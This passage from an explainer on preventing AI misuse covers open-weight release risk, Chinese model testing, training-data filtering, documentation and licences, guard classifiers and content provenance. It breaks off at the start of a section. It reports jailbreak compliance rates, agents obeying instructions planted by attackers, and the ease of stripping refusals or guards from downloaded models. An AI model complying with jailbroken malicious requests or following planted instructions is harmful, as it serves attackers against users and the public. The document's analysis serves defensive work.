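How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on what the analyst counts as already available. A powerful model behind a service should count only to the extent that attackers can get harmful help from it. An open-weight model of equal ability therefore adds a lot of risk if the service's safeguards are excellent, and less if they fail as often as they did in the US Government Accountability Office's covert tests. This is an uncomfortable basis for a decision, because poor safeguards at one company can make another company's open release look safer.

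Measuring marginal risk can also miss a large increase made in small steps. Suppose an existing open-weight model already raises the chances of our 200 attackers by 1.8 percentage points, and a new one raises them by two. The new release adds 0.2 points per person, or 0.4 expected attacks a year, and its provider can fairly say it makes little difference. But if the full two points came from ten releases by different providers, each adding 0.2 points, together they added four expected attacks a year, and each provider was responsible for only a tenth of them. A provider can correct for this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI did when it measured biological and chemical uplift against the tools available in 2021.

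### Whether open weights should meet a higher bar

A developer can't correct a mistake in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. There is therefore a good case for requiring stronger evidence before it publishes weights, and a wider margin below the threshold to allow for later improvements in fine-tuning and tools. On this view, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability may still launch the model as a service with strict safeguards, but should keep the weights private.

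Defenders of open release reply that the same freedom helps people protect themselves. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own network, without sending confidential code to a supplier, and use it for legitimate work that a cautious classifier would block. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which helps them understand how safeguards fail. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates why that matters, because every customer lost access over a jailbreak that most had nothing to do with.

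After weighing such arguments, the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the US government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Because that advice concerned the models of 2024, it gives little support to publishing the weights of a model with abilities like those OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra two years later.

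The argument that releasing a model helps defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it before anyone exploits it. Even there, defenders need time, and many systems never receive the fix. The argument is weaker in biology, because although a model might help with vaccine design as well as with a pathogen, a vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

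Delaying the release of the weights could preserve many of its benefits. The developer could first give vetted defenders access through a service, let them fix the flaws the model finds, and publish the weights months later. Researchers and small companies would still get the model, though not when it is most valuable commercially. But another developer, perhaps in another country, may publish a comparable model in the meantime. Delay is easier to justify if the model is well ahead of the open alternatives, which is also when its marginal risk is highest.

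### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish some of the most capable open-weight models, so their testing matters to people everywhere. By late 2025, they had published only limited information about it. In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four were DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which are Chinese, and Meta and xAI, which are American. A company may test without publishing the results, but outsiders then have little basis for giving it credit.

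DeepSeek disclosed more that September in a *Nature* article on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that an external risk control system raised it further. It also acknowledged that R1's better reasoning could make dangerous plans from a jailbroken version more workable, and that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. The article came out eight months after the weights, too late for people who had already downloaded them. The risk control system protects only people who install it or use a service that does.

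Some Chinese institutions test for severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, evaluated Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It sorted them into green, yellow and red risk zones and put none in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed assessment.

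The US government can test a published model without the developer's consent. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US centre, then called CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

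These differences are large, and they matter to a company choosing a model for customer service. They are a weaker guide to what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, American or Chinese. To assess that danger, the centre would need to measure the models' abilities after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The centre also has a duty to promote American technology, so it helps when a foreign body takes part, as the UK institute did in the July 2026 assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But without the developer's help, outsiders can test a model only after its release, when attackers can download it too.

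### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. If a model never learns this material, an attacker can't recover it simply by removing refusals. The safeguard also stays with the weights when people copy them. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the data for gpt-oss.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how durable this protection is. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these threats but did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

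The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly as much as 2,000 books. Safeguards that developers add after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. An attacker with enough expert text and computing power might still succeed, but would need to do far more than download an altered copy or write a few dozen examples.

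The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search engine might. The experiment used small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Removing the right material is difficult too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model on the rest. The model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

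For other kinds of misuse, there may be no separate material to remove. A model that writes and repairs software has learned much of what it needs to attack software, and a fraudster mostly needs fluent, friendly prose. A provider could filter out instructions for particular attacks, but it couldn't remove the underlying skill without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

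## Model documentation, usage policies and licences

A provider can't filter every dangerous ability out of a model, so it also relies on the developers who build on the model. The provider can warn them of the risks, recommend safeguards and forbid certain uses.

### What each document is for

Providers usually spread this information over several documents. A model card is a structured summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card goes into more detail on tests and safeguards. A developer safety guide gives practical advice, such as how to filter requests and what to test before launch. A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model or service. A licence sets the terms on which people may use, change and share a model they have downloaded. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) is a licence that forbids harmful uses.

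The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that providers of open models document intended uses, limitations, safe development practices and ways to reduce misuse. For example, the small company with the photo-editing app might learn from a model card that the model's refusals are weak for pictures of real people, and from a safety guide which filter to add. The usage policy or licence would prohibit sexual images of real people.

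*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) suggests that writing the documents can also lead developers to different decisions about how to reduce harm. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, points out that without good documentation, whoever adopts the model has to assess the risk. A town council is much worse placed to do this than the company that trained the model.

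Some providers give developers advice but no usage policy. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2024) listed models without one. One provider on the list had warned in its model card against using the model with the public without further guardrails and users' consent. But a warning in a model card isn't a contract, so a developer could ignore it without necessarily breaking any rule.

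### A service and two open-weight models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough about its practices or its main model. The scores below compare Claude 4, which Anthropic offers only as a service, with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The three companies chose or released these models by May 2025, so the scores don't describe their latest products.

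| Information disclosed | Claude 4 | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as size and architecture | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Risks and tests for them | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Usage policy and its enforcement | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Safeguards and guidance for those who use or build on the model | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

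All 13 companies stated who may use their models and for what. Meta's whole score on usage policy came from these two disclosures. It told developers which uses it forbids, but not enough about how or how often it enforces its rules, or how they vary by region. Anthropic covered all of these. DeepSeek earned no points for guidance, so a developer building on R1 got a list of forbidden uses but too little advice on preventing them.

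The open-weight companies disclosed more about their models themselves, which helps people run and adapt them, but less about the models' risks. Their users most need to know those risks because they can use the models without going through a provider. Meta's lower scores probably aren't due to the researchers overlooking information, because Meta had prepared its own submission to the index, whereas the researchers had to search for Anthropic's documents themselves.

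*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a similar difference in emphasis. Meta's Llama 4 documents cover safeguards and critical risks, but also give a lot of space to fine-tuning, energy use and model compression. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documents concentrate on test results, including those for simulated cyberattacks and the risks of letting the model act on its own.

### The EU duty to inform downstream developers

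Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems (European Commission, *Article 53*). The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

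The minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- any usage policy, and the licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable.

The minimum list of information that providers must give developers doesn't include misuse test results or the safeguards a developer should add. Article 53(1)(a) separately requires providers to record their tests, but they have to show that record only to regulators who ask for it. A developer could therefore receive everything on the list without learning that a common jailbreak defeats the model's refusals. The developer could reasonably argue that a good understanding of the model's limitations requires knowing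 this, but it would first have to suspect that something was missing.

The EU's 2025 code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks whether each item is for downstream companies, national authorities or the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Providers should offer the downstream items without waiting for a request, but they give the other items to the authorities only when the AI Office asks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers must give downstream companies the documentation, and any clarification they need, within 14 days unless the provider has a legitimate reason for delay. The code recommends publishing the information but doesn't require it.

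On the form, a provider gives a link to its usage policy or states that it has none, according to a copy from the compliance-software company Dastra. EU law thus requires a provider to disclose any usage policy it has, but this duty doesn't require it to have one.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a downstream company can file a complaint against a provider, and that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, are possible from 2 August 2026.

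Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission says that providers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model, and that the published information must include the model's capabilities and limitations. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

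A provider that forbids harmful uses in its licence may lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. In one paragraph of its guidelines, the European Commission accepts only conditions on attribution and on passing the model on under similar terms. In another, it also accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile, but a narrow ban on developing weapons, for example, would probably be acceptable. A licence that allows only research would disqualify the model from the exemption.

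A company that changes someone else's model enough to become a provider itself has to document only its changes. This spares small firms from describing training they didn't carry out, but developers who build on the modified model also need the original provider's documents.

### How complete the documents are

Most studies of model cards use Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and describe it as they like. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), which also covered cards from companies and GitHub, found that only 32% of the documentation described when people should not use the model. On Hugging Face, the most popular models were no better documented than the rest. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them.

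Mamirov and colleagues got higher figures from a sample of 100 cards. About 60% covered uses outside the model's intended scope and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially, while more than 90% described the architecture. The studies used different samples and counted different things, so the higher figures don't show that cards have improved. Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find, as usage information alone appeared under 97 different headings.

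The same researchers built an automated system that searches for public documents on a model and has three language models vote on how complete they are. Child-safety tests were worth up to four points per model, and the 50 models they scored lost 116 of the 200 available points. This is a serious gap for developers of image or chat applications, who have to decide whether children can safely use their application and whether someone could use it to abuse children.

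Results like these depend heavily on the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best providers, at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 points out of 100, tied for last place. Mamirov and colleagues gave almost half the weight to critical risks and safety tests, whereas Wan and colleagues' transparency index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model. A developer worried about misuse should therefore look at the scores for particular topics instead of the overall ranking.

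The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had made the index stricter. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to seven. These changes could explain much of the drop, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

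None of these studies measured whether better documents reduce misuse. *What's documented in AI?* included an experiment on whether more detailed cards affect how much people use a model, and its results are preliminary. Downloads don't measure what people did with a model, though an increase could mean that careful developers had found one they trusted.

### How licence terms get lost

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licences and found that almost all the licences restrict discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found responsible AI licences on only 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. Prominent model families without use restrictions included Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's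 Phi and IBM's Granite.

The restrictions also tend to disappear as people adapt models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences usually change from restrictive to permissive between a model and its descendants. The original often has Google's custom licence for Gemma or Meta's for Llama, and a later version has a standard open-source licence. The study's explanation is that pressure towards openness influences developers more than the prospect of legal enforcement does.

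Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into applications. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python files that named them, and checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They then compared the model's licence with the repository's for 362,424 links between models and software repositories. In 35.5% of the links, the two licences conflicted. In most of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and the application developer had replaced its terms with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the repositories that used models with machine-learning licences kept that type of licence.

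The 35.5% figure depends on the researchers' reading that machine-learning licences require every application to include the original terms, even if the developer's own code has a different licence. Under two other sets of compatibility rules, which don't include this requirement, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links had conflicts. Some applications also download the model from Hugging Face when they run, so a user may see the terms there even if the application's developer left them out.

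Application licences rarely include the underlying model's use restrictions. This finding is more certain than the estimate of how many developers broke the law, and it may matter more for preventing misuse, because a developer who sees only a permissive licence has no reason to look for forbidden uses. Many of these mistakes would be easy to correct. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

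### Who can enforce the rules

A company that offers a model as a service can enforce its usage policy without going to court by suspending an account, as Anthropic did when it blocked scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. A suspended user can open another account or move to another service, but the company has a chance to notice and interrupt the misuse.

To enforce a licence, the owner of an open-weight model has to find out that someone has misused the model, show that the harmful output came from it, identify the person responsible and sue, possibly in another country. Even if the owner wins, existing copies of the model remain. The Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rightsholder, or someone acting on its behalf, can enforce a licence, and that somebody would have to pay for enforcement. A woman whose colleague uses a model to make a fake nude of her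 therefore usually can't enforce its licence and would have to rely on other laws, even though she has a much stronger reason to enforce it than the company that owns the model.

The Partnership on AI suggests that services hosting AI models provide structured forms for reporting violations, check that models have adequate documentation and safety guidance, and decide in advance which licences are clear enough to act on. Hosting services could also review models before publishing them. This would catch some harmful models before anyone downloads them, but it would slow down developers who upload new versions often. It might also make the service look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

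Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. One takedown request was public only in redacted form, another removal came with no published request, and it was unclear who had asked. The case shows that a licence can give a host grounds to act quickly without a lawsuit, but also that people can use the same terms against political satire or criticism. Hosts should therefore publish takedown requests and their reasons for acting on them.

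### Whether the licences are only symbolic

Sceptics have a strong case that use restrictions in licences are mostly symbolic. People willing to commit fraud won't worry about breach of contract, and they can choose a capable model without such restrictions. Honest developers often never see the terms. The restrictions may even do harm. The Partnership on AI warns that they conflict with open-source norms and could push users towards less restricted models. If the restricted models are also the safest, the licence would make misuse easier.

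Supporters can reply that licences influence people who care about the rules. A company with lawyers is unlikely to build its business on a use that the licence forbids, and a startup can learn from a clear list of forbidden uses what the provider considers dangerous. Such licences have also become more common. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that in September 2022 only 0.54% of model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, the best-known type. The 12.1% found in 2025 covers a broader group of licences, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in definition can't account for the whole increase. Wider adoption doesn't prove that people obey the terms, especially since many models inherit their licence from a popular original.

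The argument about hosting services is weaker than it seems, because a host can ban harmful models in its own rules, whatever their licences allow. Hugging Face had a rule on consent but didn't enforce it well enough to keep deepfake models off the site. A licence helps most when the host's rules don't cover a use. Civitai's rules, for example, didn't cover models for making suggestive pictures of real people.

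On this evidence, a licence is a reasonable way to tell cooperative developers what not to build, but a provider shouldn't count it as a safeguard when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. A few specific prohibitions would work better than a general ban on harm, because a host can check whether someone is advertising a model for making nudes of celebrities much more easily than whether a model might contribute to disinformation. Providers could also authorise hosts to enforce the licence on their behalf, so that a victim's complaint could get a model removed without the provider having to sue.

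## Safety tools supplied to downstream developers

A developer who wants to follow the provider's advice still needs a way to stop harmful requests. Few small companies could train a filter themselves, so model providers and non-profits supply ready-made ones. Many of these are guard models, separate classifiers that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the company with the photo-editing app installs a guard that handles text and images, with a policy that forbids sexual images of real people. Each request then goes through five steps:

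1. A user uploads a photograph and types an instruction. The application sends both to the guard before the main model receives them.
2. The guard compares them with the policy and returns a verdict, such as "unsafe", a score between 0 and 1, or the number of the broken rule.
3. If the verdict is acceptable, the main model edits the photograph.
4. The application sends the edited picture to the guard, usually together with the request.
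5. The application shows the picture, blocks it, or escalates the case to a slower model or a human reviewer.

Checking the request first avoids generating images that would only be blocked, but the result also needs checking because an innocent-looking request can produce a nude. The developer decides how to act on each score, and might block anything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer.

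Each check also adds delay. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in the background and intervenes if it finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have seen part of the answer.

### Who writes the rules

In 2023, Meta published the first Llama Guard, a language model further trained to label text as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma come with their own definitions of unsafe text. These are convenient for a developer with no policy, but they may not suit every product, because the same text can be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health site.

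Hosted moderation services do a similar job on the provider's computers. The developer sends content to a service such as OpenAI's Moderation API and gets a verdict back. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people build the classifiers behind such services by labelling thousands of examples under a policy. The classifier learns to tell safe examples from unsafe ones but never receives the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but developers have to send their users' messages to another company.

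Other guards receive the developer's policy along with the content. OpenAI released one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, as an open-weight model in October 2025. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, which a general list of harms would probably leave out. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the non-profit ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, descriptions of what is and isn't allowed, and short examples of borderline cases. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best. The guide also advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

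This flexibility takes time and computing power, because the model reasons through the policy before it decides. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model, released in August, that needs less computing power. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and the model returns the probability of "yes" without writing out its reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral trained it partly on pairs of similar policies, using texts that broke one but not the other, so it would learn to apply the particular policy it was given.

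Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most of the open-weight safety models released in 2026 accept a developer's own policy, but warns that it is hard to measure how faithfully the models follow it. A model can score well because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, and then perform poorly for a developer whose rules are different.

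### Shared tools for acting on a verdict

A company also needs software to act on the guard's output. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) provides this software for free. It launched in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*.

Its rules engine, Osprey, takes automatic action when an event matches a rule. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that the software, which Discord originally developed, processes more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky. A second tool, Coop, queues cases for human reviewers. A developer could have Osprey block whatever the guard flags with near certainty and send doubtful cases to Coop.

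ROOST also maintains a collection of open guard models and example policies. In November 2026, ROOST announced a study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The study is meant to produce a practical guide to evaluating these tools.

### Why most flags are wrong

Like providers' own filters, guards raise mostly false alarms because harmful requests are so rare. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, and a guard catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, the guard could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

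The result depends heavily on the application. If 1% of requests to a photo-editing app were attempts to undress someone, the same guard would flag 9,500 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. About half of its flags would be right, so blocking every flagged request would be easier to justify.

A second review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower model re-examines every request the guard flagged in the first example, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

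| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the guard | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again at the second stage | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

Human reviewers now check about 285 cases instead of 10,094, and the slower model has examined only 1% of the traffic. But 14 or 15 harmful requests get through instead of five.

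The second model's error rate of 2% may be optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones the guard wrongly flagged as harmful. They might come from crime novelists, or from nurses asking about overdoses. If the second model also wrongly flags 20% of them, about 2,000 harmless requests will still be flagged, and only 4% of the final flags will be right.

OpenAI screens content about biology and self-harm in two stages. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on these subjects, and a reasoning model then reviews it. OpenAI chose classifiers that miss as little of this content as possible, because the reasoning model can't correct mistakes on content it never receives.

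### How guards perform in tests

Test scores can make a guard look more useful than it will be, because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. If half the requests in a test set were harmful, about 99% of the example guard's flags would be correct.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. The Llama Guard models caught no more than 22% of the harmful prompts. But they wrongly flagged only 1–3% of the harmless ones, so a developer who judged them by user complaints would think they were working well.

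Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts created for the study. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guards' training data. The mix of prompts probably explains part of the drop, since more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. Even so, Qwen3Guard-8B caught at most 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The score of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so guards differ in how well they handle unfamiliar requests.

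Young also found that two guards sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. An application should therefore discard any guard output that isn't a valid verdict.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 guards with two of their own. They took rules from 17 regulatory sources and wrote test requests in 13 language settings. Some requests broke a rule openly, while others pursued the same aim in professional or bureaucratic language. The last column of the table gives each guard's average F1 score on six older test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

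| Guard | Open violations caught | Disguised violations caught | False alarms, open set | False alarms, disguised set | F1 on older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B (the researchers' own) | 99% | 97% | 6% | 19% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% | 0.71 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0.55 |
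| OpenAI's hosted moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

The comparison favours the first two guards because both received the relevant rule with each request, and the researchers had trained BabelGuard on similar material. The other guards had only their built-in categories, which were not designed to cover these regulations. OpenAI's hosted service caught almost nothing here but did slightly better than Llama Guard 4 on the older tests, which suggests that its poor result reflects a mismatch between its categories and the regulations more than a faulty classifier.

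The results are still good evidence that a guard can enforce an unusual rule if the developer supplies it. gpt-oss-safeguard had a 27% false-alarm rate, but the harmless requests in that set were close copies of the harmful ones with the intent reversed, so ordinary users would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

In *PGuard* (2026), a comparison from November, the best guard for multilingual text depended on the test set and on whether the guard was checking requests or answers. A developer therefore can't choose a guard from one ranking alone.

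### Other languages, images and real failures

Some guards that work well in English fail in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which also presents its own guard platform, reports F1 scores out of 100 on a multilingual test. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, scored 94 in English and 17 in Arabic. PolyGuard, built for many languages, scored 91 in English and 85 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 was weak in both, scoring 38 and 44.

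OpenAI published an initial multilingual evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use. The evaluation doesn't directly measure how well the model applies a policy in each language, so a developer with users in Turkey or Nigeria would have to test this separately.

Images are also difficult for guard models. *PGuard* reports an average F1 of 0.47 for Llama Guard 4 across eight sets of requests that included images, with scores from 0.13 to 0.78. The photo-editing company would need to test a guard on pictures like those its users upload.

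A guard can also fail because it was built to detect other kinds of content. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of requests for misinformation in English and none in Igbo. Its built-in categories cover harassment, hate speech, and sexual and dangerous content, so a false story about an election may not fit any of them.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported failures of AI applications and checked whether guards and moderation systems would have prevented them. It found a "significant gap" in protection. Misinformation was the most common hazard. The researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells testing for AI applications, but their use of real incidents avoids the problem of artificial test prompts.

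The main model's behaviour can also make a filter look better than it is. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that filters on models' answers rarely raised false alarms, largely because the models refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones safely. The filter might still miss a harmful answer when a model did produce one. Developers should therefore test the filter on harmful answers as well as on their model's normal output.

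### Who switches the tools on

Google's Gemini API lets developers adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* adds that built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and cyberattacks, are always on.

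Developers who never open the settings therefore rely on the model's refusals for everything outside those protections. That may be reasonable for a tool that summarises invoices, but it is risky for a chat app used by teenagers. The adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a developer worried about rare but serious harm may need a stricter setting.

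Many companies appear to leave such tools off. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 57% of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, had no safety guardrails configured. Orca sells cloud security, so it benefits from alarming figures. Some of these organisations may use another company's guardrails, or run only internal tools that few people could misuse.

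Open-weight models often come without filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models offered through an API include some safety mechanisms, while developers using open models have to assemble their own from tools that often don't work together. It also found that existing filters mainly covered text, chatbots and English. Newer ones handle images more often, but Ponak notes that cost often determines whether a company checks every request or only a sample.

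Some self-hosted models are open to anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the search found 175,000 publicly reachable hosts in 130 countries, nearly half of them set up to let the model use other software tools. These systems lack the monitoring and abuse prevention that a hosted service normally provides. The search doesn't establish how many owners had added a guard themselves or how many of the machines had been misused.

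### Careless developers and determined attackers

Like other guidance, a guard helps only if the developer chooses to use it, so it prevents careless harm better than deliberate misuse. In the photo-editing app, it could stop a teenager who types a plain request and gives up when the app refuses.

The operator of a nudification site can leave the guard out. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that disabling the filters on a downloaded model often takes changing only a few lines of code.

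Determined users of someone else's application can't remove its guard, which makes misuse harder. But they can keep rewording a request, and Young's results suggest that unfamiliar wordings often get through. Developers can respond by counting each user's flags instead of judging every request separately. If false alarms occur independently in 1% of harmless requests, an innocent user who sends 20 requests has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags. Someone who keeps probing the guard may reach three quickly.

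However, false alarms on the same account aren't really independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day will also be flagged repeatedly, so a person should review the account before the developer suspends it.

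## Signed metadata and generation logs

Filters miss some harmful requests, and a request for a deceptive image can look innocent. Disclosure, the third preventive measure, is meant to help people who come across the resulting content find out that AI made it. A provider can attach a signed record of origin to the file, hide a watermark (a statistical signal) in the content itself, or keep a log of what its model has produced.

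The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users know the records as Content Credentials. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content calls for signed metadata without naming a standard. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, only C2PA's technology fits the description.

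### One image and its record

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street, brightens it in an editing program and sends it to a friend. If all the software supports Content Credentials, the process that C2PA describes goes like this:

1. The generator writes a record, called a manifest, with facts about the image, such as the date, the tool and the use of AI.
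2. It calculates a hash of the image and adds it to the record. A hash is a long number that depends on every part of the file, so changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It signs the record with a private key and includes a certificate that links the key to the company behind the generator.
4. It embeds the signed record in the image file.
5. The editing program checks the first record, brightens the image and adds a second signed record. This one describes the change and contains a hash of the new version.
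6. The friend's app checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones, and hashes the image again to see whether the result matches the record.

The file contains only the brightened version, so the friend can't repeat the hash check on the original image. They have to rely on the check that the editing program ran and recorded at the time.

If a sender crops an image in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the old record may stay in the file, but its hash will no longer match the image. If the sender then opens the cropped image in a program that does support them and exports it, the new signer implicitly vouches for the result, even though no record mentions the crop.

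### What a valid signature proves

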